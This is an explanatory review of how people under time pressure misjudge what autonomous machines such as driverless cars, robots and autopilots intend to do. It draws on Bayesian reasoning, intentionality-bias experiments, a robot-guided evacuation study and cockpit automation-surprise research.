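# How people under time pressure misread the intentions of autonomous machines

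## What it means to misread a machine's intention

An autonomous machine selects and carries out actions for some time without a person commanding each one. Examples include autopilots, driverless taxis, delivery robots and some military drones. People usually don't have to think about what these machines are doing, but occasionally one does something unexpected, and the people nearby have a few seconds to work out what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Psychologists, aviation researchers, traffic engineers and accident investigators have all studied that judgement, often in separate literatures that use different terms.

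A machine's intention, as the term is used here, is what the machine is set to do next and the goal that its design or current instructions give that action. For example, a driverless car near a crossing may be set to stop at the line so that someone can cross. "Intention" is an awkward word for something that may have no mind, and using it here doesn't imply that the car thinks. A person misreads a machine's intention when their belief about it differs from what the machine was set to do.

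The number of accidents is a poor measure of how often people misread machines' intentions, partly because a machine can fail to do what it was set to do. If a car is set to stop and its brakes fail, a pedestrian who expected it to stop read its intention correctly but is still in danger. Many people must also misread a machine and come to no harm.

### Three ways to predict one car

The usual vocabulary for this kind of judgement comes from philosophy. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting the moves of a chess-playing computer. They also work for a car. Suppose a driverless car is approaching a zebra crossing at 10 metres per second (36 kilometres an hour) while a woman waits at the kerb.

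Using the physical stance, she predicts what the car will do from its actual state and the laws of nature. If the brakes slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, it needs 10 metres to stop. If only 8 metres remain, it will roll onto the crossing whatever its software computes. Dennett held that people can predict a malfunction only from this stance, because only this stance includes details such as ice on the road or a worn brake pad.

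The design stance ignores a machine's physical details and assumes that each part works as designed. Someone who knows that the software stops the car for any pedestrian within two metres of a crossing can predict the stop without knowing what the brakes are made of. The prediction fails if the machine breaks.

When she takes the intentional stance, she treats the car as if it had beliefs and goals, and predicts that it will do what makes sense given them. The car "knows" she is there and "wants" to avoid hitting her, so she expects it to stop. This prediction depends on the car being well designed as well as in working order. If the software mistakes her for a signpost, the prediction fails even though every component works.

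The intentional stance is fragile, but people can use it without knowing how a machine works. Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, and a person at the kerb knows far less about an autonomous car than those designers knew about their programs. He treated the choice of stance as a practical matter, so the same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the machine, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it. In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) argue that people also move between stances with robots, according to which works best, and that treating a robot as if it had mental states does not require it to have any.

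Dennett observed in his paper that when a prediction about another person fails, we first adjust what we suppose the person knows or wants ("he must not have heard") and only later question whether the person is rational at all. Someone who carries this habit over to machines will respond to a car that fails to slow by revising what they suppose it knows or wants. They will consider a malfunction only later, possibly after the car has reached them.

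People seem to describe driverless cars in terms of purpose without much prompting. Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, showed 54 people short animated traffic scenes from above and asked them, among other things, to describe what a blue car did. Of the 361 descriptions, 138 (38 per cent) mentioned goals or intentions. The researchers called the car self-driving to half the participants and just a car to the other half. A second group of 382 people then rated how much purpose they found in the first group's explanations, and the label made no significant difference. The 38 per cent figure is uncertain, though, because the researchers counted phrases such as "wait to" and "need to", which people also use loosely, and had told the participants where the blue car was going. The participants could also replay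 the scene, which a pedestrian at a kerb cannot do.

Experiments in this field often ask people to choose between a "mentalistic" and a "mechanistic" explanation of a machine's behavior. In Marchesi and colleagues' questionnaire, the mechanistic option covered both calibration and malfunction, and both were classed under the design stance. Dennett would have classed malfunction under the physical stance. A participant who picks the mechanistic answer may believe that the robot is working as designed or that it is broken, and someone standing in front of the robot should respond differently in each case.

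### Five misreadings

A person can get a machine's intention wrong in at least five ways. The examples are invented.

- Purpose seen in a fault: a delivery robot with a jammed wheel curves towards a cyclist, who thinks it is trying to cut her off.
- A fault seen in a purposeful act: a driverless car stops for a dog that the driver behind cannot see, and he decides it has broken down and pulls out to pass.
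- The wrong next action predicted: a man sees a driverless car slow down and steps into the side street it is slowing down to enter.
- The wrong mode assumed: a driver takes her hands off the wheel, unaware that her tap on the brake has just switched the automatic steering off.
- The act credited to the wrong author: a guard blames a drone's owner for hovering over a fence while a thief who has seized the radio link is flying it.

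A mode is a setting that determines how an automated system responds to the same input or situation. People who mistake the mode usually also make a wrong prediction. This often leads to what aviation researchers call an automation surprise, in which the system does something its operator did not expect or fails to do something the operator did expect. Mistaking the mode is listed separately because it needs a different remedy. The driver needed information about the state of her own car, whereas the man in the side street needed to know where the car was going.

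Mistaking who or what controls a machine can affect whom people blame afterwards. It also affects how they predict the machine's next move, because whoever is giving the instructions will give the next one. A drone under its owner's control, for example, may leave when a guard shouts. The controller may be the machine's own software, a remote operator, an owner or an attacker, and the machine's movement alone may not reveal which.

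Small cues can change whether people see a robot's failure as accidental or deliberate. In *When robots appear to have a mind*, van der Woerdt and Haselager showed 63 people videos of a small humanoid robot failing at simple tasks. In one version, a toy giraffe slipped from the robot's hands on the way to a box. In another, the robot gripped the giraffe properly and then threw it away. On a five-point scale of agency, meaning roughly control over the situation and the ability to make its own decisions, the robots that dropped things averaged 2.12 and those that threw them averaged 2.80. The researchers had staged both kinds of failure, so the difference came from how the movement looked. Neither average is high, so a viewer could rate the throwing robot above the dropping one and still think it had rather little agency.

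Observers may also disagree more about a machine's intentions than about a person's. Petrovych, Thellman and Ziemke (2018), in *Human Interpretation of Goal-Directed Autonomous Car Behavior*, showed 49 people pictures and one-line descriptions of a car in traffic. One group saw a driver and the other saw an empty seat. The two groups gave nearly the same average ratings of how intentional the behaviour was. Agreement among raters was 0.96 with a driver and 0.80 without, on an index where 1 is perfect, but the groups were so small that the margins of error overlap. Raters judged unwelcome behaviour more intentional without a driver (3.71 on a seven-point scale) than with one (2.97). Four of the 23 people in the driverless group said afterwards that they had not noticed the driver was missing. They had attributed the car's behaviour to an absent driver, even though they were looking at a still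 photograph and faced no traffic.

### The time budget

None of those participants had to get out of the way. In the street, the cockpit or the field, a person has a time budget, which is the time between the first visible sign of what a machine is doing and the last moment when they can still respond usefully. Say the woman from the kerb is now in the road, and the car is 30 metres away and moving at 10 metres per second when she could first see that it is not slowing. It will reach her in three seconds. If she needs one second to jump clear, her budget is two seconds.

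The situation sets the time budget, which depends on speed, distance and how early the machine's behaviour becomes visible. Time passes whether or not anyone is watching. This distinguishes the budget from two other things that studies often conflate with it as "pressure".

Divided attention is different from time pressure. Someone who has two seconds to judge what a machine will do, and spends the first looking at her phone, still has a two-second limit but has used half of it on something else. In *Cognitive load affects early processes involved in mentalizing robot behaviour*, Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2022) had people hold a pattern of black and white squares in memory while they interpreted pictures of a robot. A harder pattern left less attention for the robot but did not reduce the time available, so results of this kind are only indirect evidence about people under time pressure.

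Stress is distinct from a time limit, and an experimenter can change either without changing the other. Pursuit's *Stressed and rushed?* describes an experiment that used both. Researchers induced stress, confirmed it by measuring cortisol in participants' saliva, and had them make 72 decisions about packing a backpack within a time limit. The feeling of being rushed is also distinct from the deadline itself. In *Time-pressure perception and decision making*, Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello distinguish time constraints from perceived time pressure and compare models in which the feeling depends on a ratio of times or on the difference between them.

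These distinctions are hard to make in real emergencies. *Effects of Acute Stress on Aircrew Performance*, a review of research going back to the Second World War, notes that pilots in trouble often have to carry out procedures they seldom practise under high workload, time pressure and ambiguous indications. An accident report can show that a crew misjudged the automation in such conditions, but it will rarely show which condition caused the error. This matters because the remedies differ. An earlier signal gives people more time, while a distracted person needs something that gets their attention.

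### Reading intention as inference

What does a person do with a budget of two seconds? One answer treats the reading of intention as Bayesian inference, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. The observer starts with a prior expectation, a belief about what the machine will do that she held before watching it in the present situation. She then sees it move. How far the movement should shift her depends on the likelihood ratio: how probable that movement is if the machine has one intention, divided by how probable it is if the machine has the other. For a car that will either yield or not,

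$$\frac{P(\text{yield}\mid\text{movement})}{P(\text{not}\mid\text{movement})}=\frac{P(\text{yield})}{P(\text{not})}\times\frac{P(\text{movement}\mid\text{yield})}{P(\text{movement}\mid\text{not})}$$

In words, posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

Suppose the woman's experience gives odds of 9 to 1, or 90 per cent, that a car will yield, but this car will not. Suppose too that each half-second of this car's movement is twice as likely from a car that will not yield as from one that will, so each half-second halves the odds. After one second the odds are 2.25 to 1, and she still thinks there is a 69 per cent chance that the car will yield. After two seconds they are 0.56 to 1, or 36 per cent. The table also shows an observer who starts with no expectation either way and one who starts at 99 to 1.

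| Time watched | Prior odds 1 to 1 | Prior odds 9 to 1 | Prior odds 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.5 s | 33% | 82% | 98% |
| 1 s | 20% | 69% | 96% |
| 1.5 s | 11% | 53% | 93% |
| 2 s | 6% | 36% | 86% |
| 3 s | 2% | 12% | 61% |

All three see the same car and reason correctly. After a short look, a person's judgment still rests mostly on what they expected beforehand, and a stronger expectation takes a longer look to overturn. If the woman in the road has two seconds and spends the first looking at her phone, she reaches the last useful moment at 69 per cent instead of 36. She would also be at 69 per cent if she had only one second and spent it watching the car, so an observer can easily confuse time pressure with divided attention.

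Relying on a prior expectation can be reasonable. If nine cars in ten yield, then expecting a car to yield is right nine times in ten, and there may be no time for anything better. The expectation becomes a problem when it comes from somewhere else, such as years of experience with human drivers, and the machine behaves differently. A belief about what the machine will do also does not by itself determine how to act. A careful person would not step in front of a car on a 90 per cent chance that it will stop, and someone who jumps back at the slightest doubt will jump back from many cars that were going to yield.

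Researchers have begun to apply this way of thinking to real roads. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023) defines surprise as a violation of an individual observer's expectations, so the same manoeuvre can surprise one driver and not another. The researchers, who work at the driverless-car company Waymo, computed surprise for two incidents that Waymo vehicles had recorded, a sudden cut-in and an abrupt stop during a turn. Their work makes it plausible that such beliefs can be quantified outside a laboratory. But the expectations they used came from a machine-learned model of traffic, so it remains open whether drivers hold beliefs of that form.

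The constant ratio of 2 is also a simplification. *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (2024) notes that an approaching car's image grows slowly while the car is far away. The first half-seconds of a real approach may therefore carry less evidence than the later ones. The same paper cites findings that pedestrians take low speed, especially close by, as a sign of yielding, and cross more readily when a car stops well short of the crossing. These cues have a high likelihood ratio, but a gentle, efficient slowing-down may not. In the simulations of *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model* (2025), a pedestrian could need a long time to gather enough evidence that a car was yielding, even when it was yielding comfortably. In these terms, legibility, meaning how quickly and correctly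 an observer can infer a machine's goal from its movement or signals, amounts to how much evidence each half-second provides.

People are not exact Bayesians either. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people single clues of 16 different strengths about an event with even odds. Participants gave strong clues too little weight and weak clues too much, treating the weakest as about twice as strong as they were. Underinference begins at a likelihood ratio of about 2, which the paper's fitted curve would turn into roughly 1.95, a trivial loss. In a further treatment, participants who received several clues gave too little weight to how many there were. This matters more here because four half-seconds of movement are four clues, so a real observer may well lag behind the table. How far is hard to say, since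 the experiment was a variant of drawing poker chips from bags and involved no physical danger.

Two assumptions in the calculation are more doubtful than its numbers. The first is that each half-second provides independent evidence. A car that has held its speed for one second will probably hold it for the next, so later observations partly repeat earlier ones. The second is that there are only two possible explanations. Bayes' rule redistributes belief only among the explanations an observer already considers. If the true cause is a jammed wheel or a hijacked radio link and she never considers it, watching longer won't lead her to it, and she will grow more confident in whichever wrong explanation fits best.

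This Bayesian account is a model that has to be tested against the experiments and incident records, and it has at least one serious rival. Some psychologists propose an intentionality bias, a tendency to judge an act as done on purpose unless one has time to think otherwise. On the Bayesian account, people in a hurry fall back on whatever they expected beforehand, which might be malice, a breakdown or a polite stop. If the bias is real, haste pushes them towards seeing purpose, even when they had expected a fault.

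## Laboratory experiments on snap judgements of purpose

Rosset (2008), in *It's no accident*, showed people sentences such as "He set the house on fire", which can describe arson or a dropped candle, and asked whether each person had acted on purpose or by accident. The half of the participants who had to answer within 2.4 seconds judged significantly more of the acts intentional than the half who could take their time. The idea of an intentionality bias is based largely on this result.

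Rosset explained the effect of time pressure with two mental processes. The first is fast and automatic and treats every act as intentional. The second is slower and takes effort, and it can overrule the first when an accident seems more likely. A deadline cuts the second process short, so people judge more acts to be intentional.

Two further studies supported the same conclusion. When Rosset asked people to describe ambiguous acts in their own words, without reminding them that accidents happen, they interpreted more of the acts as intentional, even "She broke the vase". In the last study, one group sorted 12 sentences into intentional and unintentional acts, while another sorted them into pleasant and unpleasant ones. The first group later remembered more of the unintentional sentences, which suggests that deciding something was an accident takes extra mental work.

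If people treat machines the same way, a hurried cyclist will tend to think a swerving delivery robot is aiming at her, even if she has seen its wheels jam before. The Bayesian account predicts that she will suspect a jammed wheel instead.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow (2012) repeated the comparison in *Intentional Inferences are Not More Likely Than Unintentional Ones* and found that people in a hurry were no more likely to judge ambiguous acts intentional. Participants also answered faster and more consistently about unintentional acts than about intentional ones, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that judging an act accidental takes longer.

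The doctoral thesis *Intentionality Attribution to Social Robots* (Zerka, 2023) breaks down Hughes and colleagues' results by type of sentence. The deadline made no difference to how people judged the ambiguous sentences, but it did affect the control sentences, which described clear accidents or clearly deliberate acts. People in a hurry called more of the accidents intentional and fewer of the deliberate acts intentional. A bias towards purpose should have raised both figures.

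A deadline can also make people anxious or careless, so it is an imprecise test of Rosset's theory. In two experiments published in 2025, psychologists replaced the deadline with a memory task. Participants watched a video of a finger going down on a key. The researchers had told them that either the person was pressing the key or a mechanism underneath was pulling the finger down. In fact, every trial showed the same pulled finger, so "intentional" was always the wrong answer. Some participants had to remember six digits while they watched, some one digit and some none.

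The 42 people in the laboratory judged 62.5 per cent of the movements intentional, and the 323 people in an online version judged 61.1 per cent so. Memory load made no significant difference in either experiment. Online, the figure rose from 59.1 per cent with no digits to remember to 63.4 per cent with six. Chance could easily produce a gap that small, though a sample of this size can't rule out a real effect of several points. The online memory task may also have been too easy, because people with six digits to remember did almost as well as people with one (21.4 correct out of 24, against 22.0).

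People did tend to judge the key presses intentional, but the tendency was about as strong whether or not their minds were occupied. No special bias is needed to explain it. People usually press keys because they want to, and anyone relying on that expectation would have answered "intentional" most of the time.

### Robots that burn the meal

Zerka adapted Rosset's sentences to describe robots in her experiments. She recruited 288 people from a Polish online panel and analysed the answers of 206. Each person first looked for five seconds at a picture of a man called Robert, a mechanical-looking robot or a very human-looking robot. They then judged 22 sentences about the one they had seen, such as "Robot burnt the meal". Three of the six groups had Rosset's limit of 2.4 seconds per sentence. The table shows the share of "on purpose" answers, averaged over the man and both robots.

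| Kind of act | Example | No time limit | 2.4-second limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typically accidental | burnt the meal | .254 | .356 |
| Typically intentional | deleted the email | .690 | .520 |
| Plainly accidental | fell down the stairs | .088 | .221 |
| Plainly intentional | typed the email | .855 | .675 |

All four changes were statistically significant. Zerka follows Rosset in treating the typically accidental acts as the best test, and concludes that the intentionality bias is at least as strong for robots as for humans. Taken alone, the results for those acts seem to support this conclusion, although hurried people still judged nearly two thirds of them accidental. But hurried people also mistook more deliberate acts for accidents, as well as more accidents for deliberate acts.

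Signal detection theory is a standard way to separate two reasons why answers like these might change. A smoke alarm with a low criterion needs little evidence to go off, so it goes off for burnt toast but also catches every fire. An alarm with poor sensitivity is bad at telling fires from toast, so it goes off for toast and misses fires. Under Rosset's theory, being in a hurry should lower people's criterion, so that they need less evidence to say "on purpose".

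Zerka did not run this analysis. The figures that follow are a new calculation from her group means. Let $H$ be the share of "on purpose" answers for typically intentional acts and $F$ the share for typically accidental ones. The function $z$ turns a share into the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the curve below it. Sensitivity ($d'$) and criterion ($c$) are then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H)+z(F)}{2}$$

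Without a time limit, $z(.690)$ is 0.50 and $z(.254)$ is −0.66, which gives a sensitivity of 1.16 and a criterion of 0.08. With the limit, the two values are 0.05 and −0.37, so sensitivity drops to 0.42 and the criterion rises to 0.16. A criterion above zero means a lean towards answering "by accident". The deadline reduced people's ability to tell the two kinds of act apart by more than half, and made them lean slightly more towards "by accident".

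A pure bias would have shifted the criterion and left sensitivity at 1.16. A shift that raised the figure for accidents to .356 would also have raised the figure for deliberate acts, from .690 to about .78. In Zerka's data, the figure for deliberate acts fell to .520.

The plain sentences give the same picture, and so, nearly, does a second experiment in which Zerka showed people only robots.

| Experiment and kind of act | Sensitivity, no limit | Sensitivity, 2.4 s | Criterion, no limit | Criterion, 2.4 s |
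|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, typical acts | 1.16 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| First, plain acts | 2.41 | 1.22 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Second, typical acts | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Second, plain acts | 2.09 | 1.24 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

In the second experiment, the criterion moved towards "on purpose" by only about 0.05, while sensitivity fell by 0.54 for the typical acts and 0.85 for the plain ones.

A simpler model, without normal curves, supports the same conclusion. Hurried people in the first experiment answered as if they had guessed on about 62 per cent of the typical sentences and 41 per cent of the plain ones, and had said "on purpose" for just over 40 per cent of their guesses. Such guessing leads people to call more accidents purposeful, even though they have no particular bias towards that answer.

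### How far to trust the calculation

The averages in the first experiment combine answers about Robert and answers about robots. When Zerka analysed them separately, the fall for typically intentional acts was significant only for Robert. For the robots, the clear result there is the rise for accidents, which a bias could also produce. The second experiment found a significant fall for robots, from .533 to .447, but two of its four groups under time pressure came from the first experiment, so it is only partly an independent test.

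The label "typically intentional" also suits Robert better than a robot. In Zerka's pilot study, 57 per cent of people thought Robert had ignored a question on purpose, but only 26 per cent thought the robot had. The sentences are deliberately ambiguous, so nobody can say which answer is correct. Sensitivity here therefore measures how much hurried people agree with the usual reading, which is less settled for robots.

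Zerka removed 58 participants who had missed more than a quarter of the answers on at least one set of sentences, and she attributes the missing answers to the deadline. If all 58 were in the groups with a time limit, those groups lost roughly a third of their members. She removed another 24 because they gave clear accidents and clearly deliberate acts the same score. Removing these 24 probably hid some of the effect of time pressure, since they couldn't tell the two kinds of act apart.

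Exclusions like these can remove far more hurried participants than unhurried ones. Roberts, Handley and Polito (2022), in *Does speeded decision-making reveal tacit teleological tendencies?*, studied a related idea, that people in a hurry see purpose in nature. Participants judged statements such as "The Earth has a moon in order to control the tides", and some participants had 3.2 seconds for each. The researchers applied the field's usual rules, dropping anyone who got too many control statements wrong or missed too many deadlines. This removed 38 per cent of the hurried group and 10 per cent of the unhurried group in the first study, and 61 per cent and 5 per cent in the second.

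The people who stayed in were better at resisting tempting wrong answers. In the first study, they averaged 3.6 out of 7 on a test of that skill, compared with 2.4 for those the rules removed. A study with such rules compares a select group of hurried people with a fairly ordinary group of unhurried ones. Here the distortion probably made haste look less harmful than it was, because people with low scores on the test also saw more purpose in nature. In Zerka's data, it could make haste look either more or less harmful.

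Roberts and colleagues also found that hurried people accepted more statements that were simply false, such as that houses have doorbells in order to make dogs bark. Relative to the ordinary variation between people, haste affected these false statements more than the statements about nature. In raw percentages, it affected the statements about nature more, with a change of 17 points compared with 8 for the false statements in the first study. Still, hurried people made errors unrelated to a hidden belief about nature, and the calculation from Zerka's figures suggests something similar about accidents.

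### "On purpose" or "as programmed"

Zerka found that people said "on purpose" more often about the robots' typical accidents than about Robert's, and the deadline did not significantly change that gap. Whether the robot looked like a machine or a person also made no significant difference. Zerka reports that Eisenkoeck and Moore had found the same gap in 2017 without a deadline or pictures.

Her explanation is that people think of robots as machines that don't make mistakes, so if a robot breaks a vase, somebody must have programmed it to. People who answer "on purpose" would then mean only "as programmed", and would be taking the design stance rather than crediting the robot with a wish to break vases.

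The two meanings lead to different predictions. Someone who thinks a robot broke a vase out of spite may expect it to break the lamp next, while someone who thinks it followed its program may expect it to continue its round. If the gripper slipped, both have misread the robot's intention, and neither will think to keep clear of a faulty arm. Researchers can't distinguish the two beliefs if participants can answer only "on purpose" or "by accident".

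Zerka's second experiment provides slight evidence that expectations about machines affect these judgements. Some participants first watched a 23-second video of another robot, either an industrial arm carving wood or a humanoid walking and waving. They gave fewer "on purpose" answers for typical accidents than participants who watched no video (.262 against .328). Zerka suggests that seeing a robot move made robots seem more fallible. That is plausible, but a video without a robot might have had the same effect, and the experiment did not test this.

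Monroe, Reeder and James (2015), in *Perceptions of Intentionality for Goal-Related Action*, found that people judge simple, concrete acts intentional regardless of what they know about the actor's state of mind. People may therefore say that a robot acted "on purpose" without thinking that it has a mind.

Grammar also affects judgements of intention. "Frank exchanged products with Steven" describes the same event as "Steven exchanged products with Frank", but Strickland, Fischer and colleagues found in *Syntactic Biases in Intentionality Judgments* (2011) that people rated the subject of such sentences as acting more intentionally than the other man (5.63 against 5.01 on a seven-point scale). They also asked 14 French speakers to judge sentences as quickly as possible. With one class of verbs, the participants correctly judged 94 per cent of intentional acts but only 82 per cent of unintentional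 ones. With another class, whose subject linguists regard as a grammatical object moved into subject position, they correctly judged 88 per cent of both.

"Robot broke the vase" makes the robot the subject, as do all of Zerka's sentences, and this may nudge readers towards seeing purpose. Someone who walks in on a robot standing over a broken vase has no sentence to influence them. But wording can't fully explain the tendency, because the finger videos had no sentences and people still tended to see purpose in them.

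### How quickly people choose a mental description

Spatola and colleagues came closer to separating the two meanings. They showed participants a short picture story about iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, and asked them to choose between a mental and a mechanical description. The mental one might be that iCub understood that a girl wanted the ball, and the mechanical one that iCub tracked her hand movements.

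In the first experiment, 79 people saw picture stories with either a mechanical or a mental description, then saw the other description and decided whether to switch to it. They switched from the mechanical description to the mental one about 0.37 seconds faster than from the mental to the mechanical, which fits the idea that mental descriptions come more easily. But the researchers dropped nine of the 34 stories from later experiments because their two descriptions differed too much in length, which could have affected reading speed.

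The other three experiments each recruited 72 people and varied when they had to hold the pattern in memory.

| When people held the pattern | Mental description faster, hard pattern | Effect of harder pattern on how often people chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout the pictures and the choice | by 0.21 s | none found |
| During the choice only | no significant difference | none found |
| During the pictures only | by 0.40 s | about 5 percentage points more |

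With an easy pattern, speed did not differ significantly in any of the three. Spatola and colleagues conclude that people form a mental picture of the robot's behaviour more readily if they are under mental load while watching it, and that load while choosing matters much less. The result in the last row is the least certain, because the difference in speed disappeared in a second analysis that combined speed with choice.

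These experiments measure how fast people choose a mental description much more than how often they choose one, and the researchers say they set out to study speed. The only evidence on whether a person at a kerb would end up with a different belief about a robot is a small shift in one of the three experiments. Participants also weren't making snap judgements, because they had five seconds with the pictures and could not answer until the descriptions had been on screen for three more seconds.

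The mental descriptions also differ from Rosset's "on purpose". Preferring mental language under load is not in itself a misreading. "iCub understood that the girl wants the ball" may be a convenient summary of what the robot is set to do, and a person who chooses it may still predict the robot's behaviour well.

### Following a robot through smoke

Unlike participants in these experiments, those in a 2016 study by Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology had to act on their judgements. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* describes how each participant saw a robot perform an ordinary task and then chose whether to follow it in a simulated fire.

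Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes an experiment in which forty-two volunteers, most of them students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. For some, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. For several others, it stopped, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. Once the volunteers were in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot stood outside the door, lit up in red, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building and away from the marked exit the volunteers had come in through.

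Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 people followed the robot's directions, two waited beside it for further instructions and three left by the marked exit. He had expected people to ignore a robot that had already failed them. According to Georgia Tech, people questioned the robot only when it made obvious mistakes during the fire itself, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

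The volunteers acted as if the robot was meant to lead them to safety, although some had good evidence that it was faulty. This is an example of seeing purpose in a fault, one of the five misreadings. The volunteers were probably also wrong about who was controlling the robot, because a hidden researcher was driving it.

It is less clear that time pressure caused any of this, because every volunteer experienced the smoke and the alarm, leaving no calm group for comparison. The researchers suspect that the robot became an authority figure and that people trusted it more because they were in a hurry. The nearest comparison is the team's earlier work in virtual environments, where people did not follow a robot that had made mistakes. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that real danger makes people more willing to hand responsibility to a machine. That may be right, but the smoke-filled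 building differed from the virtual environments in many other ways.

The volunteers also had some reason to follow the robot. The way they had come in was full of smoke, and a machine labelled as an emergency guide might well have had information about where the fire was. Some may have suspected an exercise and assumed that the university would not let them come to harm. The researchers recorded where people went, which is only indirect evidence of what the volunteers believed the robot was doing.

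No exact replication of the 2016 experiment seems to have followed, and the nearest results are mixed. Wagner, whose group ran that experiment, knew of only one evacuation test by others that used a physical robot and human subjects (*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, 2021). About 12 per cent of the evacuees in the outside test followed the robot's guidance.

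Other people seem to strongly influence whether evacuees follow a robot. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) notes that people in the group's earlier simulations often followed the crowd despite the robot's suggestions. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found that when the robot and the crowd disagreed, an explanation from the robot made people more likely to follow it. In *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues ran another physical evacuation, with 14 people, but used it to build a model that predicts where evacuees will walk.

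In a 2024 talk, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, Wagner still held that people tend to rely on robots when they should not. The 12 per cent figure and the crowd simulations suggest that this tendency depends heavily on who else is there to follow.

### What sentences and pictures leave out

Someone who reads a sentence such as "Robot broke the window" learns which object acted, what happened and that the action is over. A driver who sees a machine drift across the lane line has to work all of that out from the movement. The deadline in Rosset's and Zerka's experiments also includes reading time, so a slow reader looks the same as someone who is slow to judge purpose.

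Extra time also has a different effect on the road than in the laboratory. Someone given ten seconds to judge a sentence instead of two has longer to think, but the sentence stays the same. Someone who watches a car for longer also sees more of what it does. Haste could therefore cause misreadings on the road because people have seen too little, even if it had no effect on how they reason about sentences.

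Participants in these experiments judge whether a finished act was deliberate, but a person in the path of a machine needs to know what it will do next. A driver may correctly judge that the car in front has stopped on purpose and still be wrong about when it will move off. The experiments are relevant to confusions between purpose and fault, but hardly at all to mistakes about a machine's next action, its mode or who is controlling it.

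Participants face no consequences for misjudging a sentence, which limits what the criterion in Zerka's data can show. Zerka cites a suggestion by Moore and Pope that people may have evolved to tolerate one error more than the other, since mistaking an accident for an attack is often safer than the reverse. If so, people in danger should need less evidence before they see purpose. A criterion that barely moves when someone judges burnt meals on a home computer is weak evidence of how a soldier would judge a drone turning towards him.

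Researchers can add only limited danger to an experiment. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) notes that participants could panic and get hurt in a sham emergency, and that it is hard to make one convincing when they know they are in an experiment. Wagner argues that researchers can't assume laboratory results will carry over to real emergencies, and wants them to check those results in experiments with real robots in realistic conditions.

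Finally, most participants knew little about the machines they were judging. Only 12 participants in Zerka's first experiment worked or studied in a field related to technology, and participants learned about their robot only from a single picture. A pilot surprised by an autopilot may have spent hundreds of hours using it, and has detailed expectations about what it does.

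## Simulator, test-track and survey studies of pilots and drivers in charge of automation

Airline pilots worked with autonomous machines long before driverless cars appeared. In 1989 the aviation researcher Earl Wiener reported that the most common questions in computerised cockpits were "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?", all of which concern the machine's intention. Woods and Sarter (1998) heard other questions from pilots, such as "How did I get into this mode?", and used them in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* to explain how automation surprises arise.

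An airliner's flight management system can steer, climb and descend by itself in many different modes. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, collected 28 reports from Boeing 737-300 pilots of mode changes that nobody had commanded. The commonest kind shows how a surprise develops:

1. The mode changes by itself. The pilot has chosen a rate of climb and the system is holding it, but the climb is too steep and the aircraft is losing speed. The system switches to a mode that protects the speed and lets the rate of climb vary.
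2. The display shows the change weakly. A few letters change on one of the instruments.
3. The pilot misses the letters, predicts from the old mode and expects the aircraft to go on climbing at the chosen rate.
4. The aircraft's movement provides the first clue. The climb suddenly slackens, although nobody has touched the controls.

Woods and Sarter found that crews usually discover this kind of mistake from the aircraft's movement rather than from the display. The time available to respond starts when the letters change, so much of it may have passed before the pilot starts to think about the problem. They argue that surprises are most likely when a system acts without an immediate command, its users don't fully understand it, and it gives them little feedback about what it is doing.

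People can take even longer to detect a surprise when the machine does nothing. One crew in Sarter and Woods's survey had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000, and they didn't enter the new altitude in the computer. When they reached the point where the display showed the descent beginning, the aircraft flew on level, and its speed fell from 280 knots to 190. Once the pilots started the descent themselves, the system flew the aircraft down at 6,000 feet per minute to regain its planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control. The crew had no visible sign of the problem at first, because an aircraft in level flight looks the same whether or not it is about to descend.

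### What pilots know about their automation

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline. The 135 who replied had flown the 737-300 for an average of 944 hours. About two thirds agreed that its automation still did things that surprised them, and 45 per cent agreed that it had modes or features they did not understand. Surprise was more common among pilots who had never flown a computerised cockpit before (72 per cent) than among the 19 who had (42 per cent).

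Many of the surprises concerned the mode that flies a programmed climb or descent. In 25 reports, pilots said they could not follow how the system calculated its path, and so could not always anticipate what it would do. Only 15 per cent of the pilots replied, and those who had experienced a memorable surprise were probably more likely to reply. The survey is therefore better evidence of the kinds of surprise that occur than of how often.

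The researchers then tested 20 pilots on a training simulator. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in service, and six were finishing their training on it. Each flew for an hour from Los Angeles towards San Francisco while the researchers asked what the system would do next and how the pilot would handle various problems.

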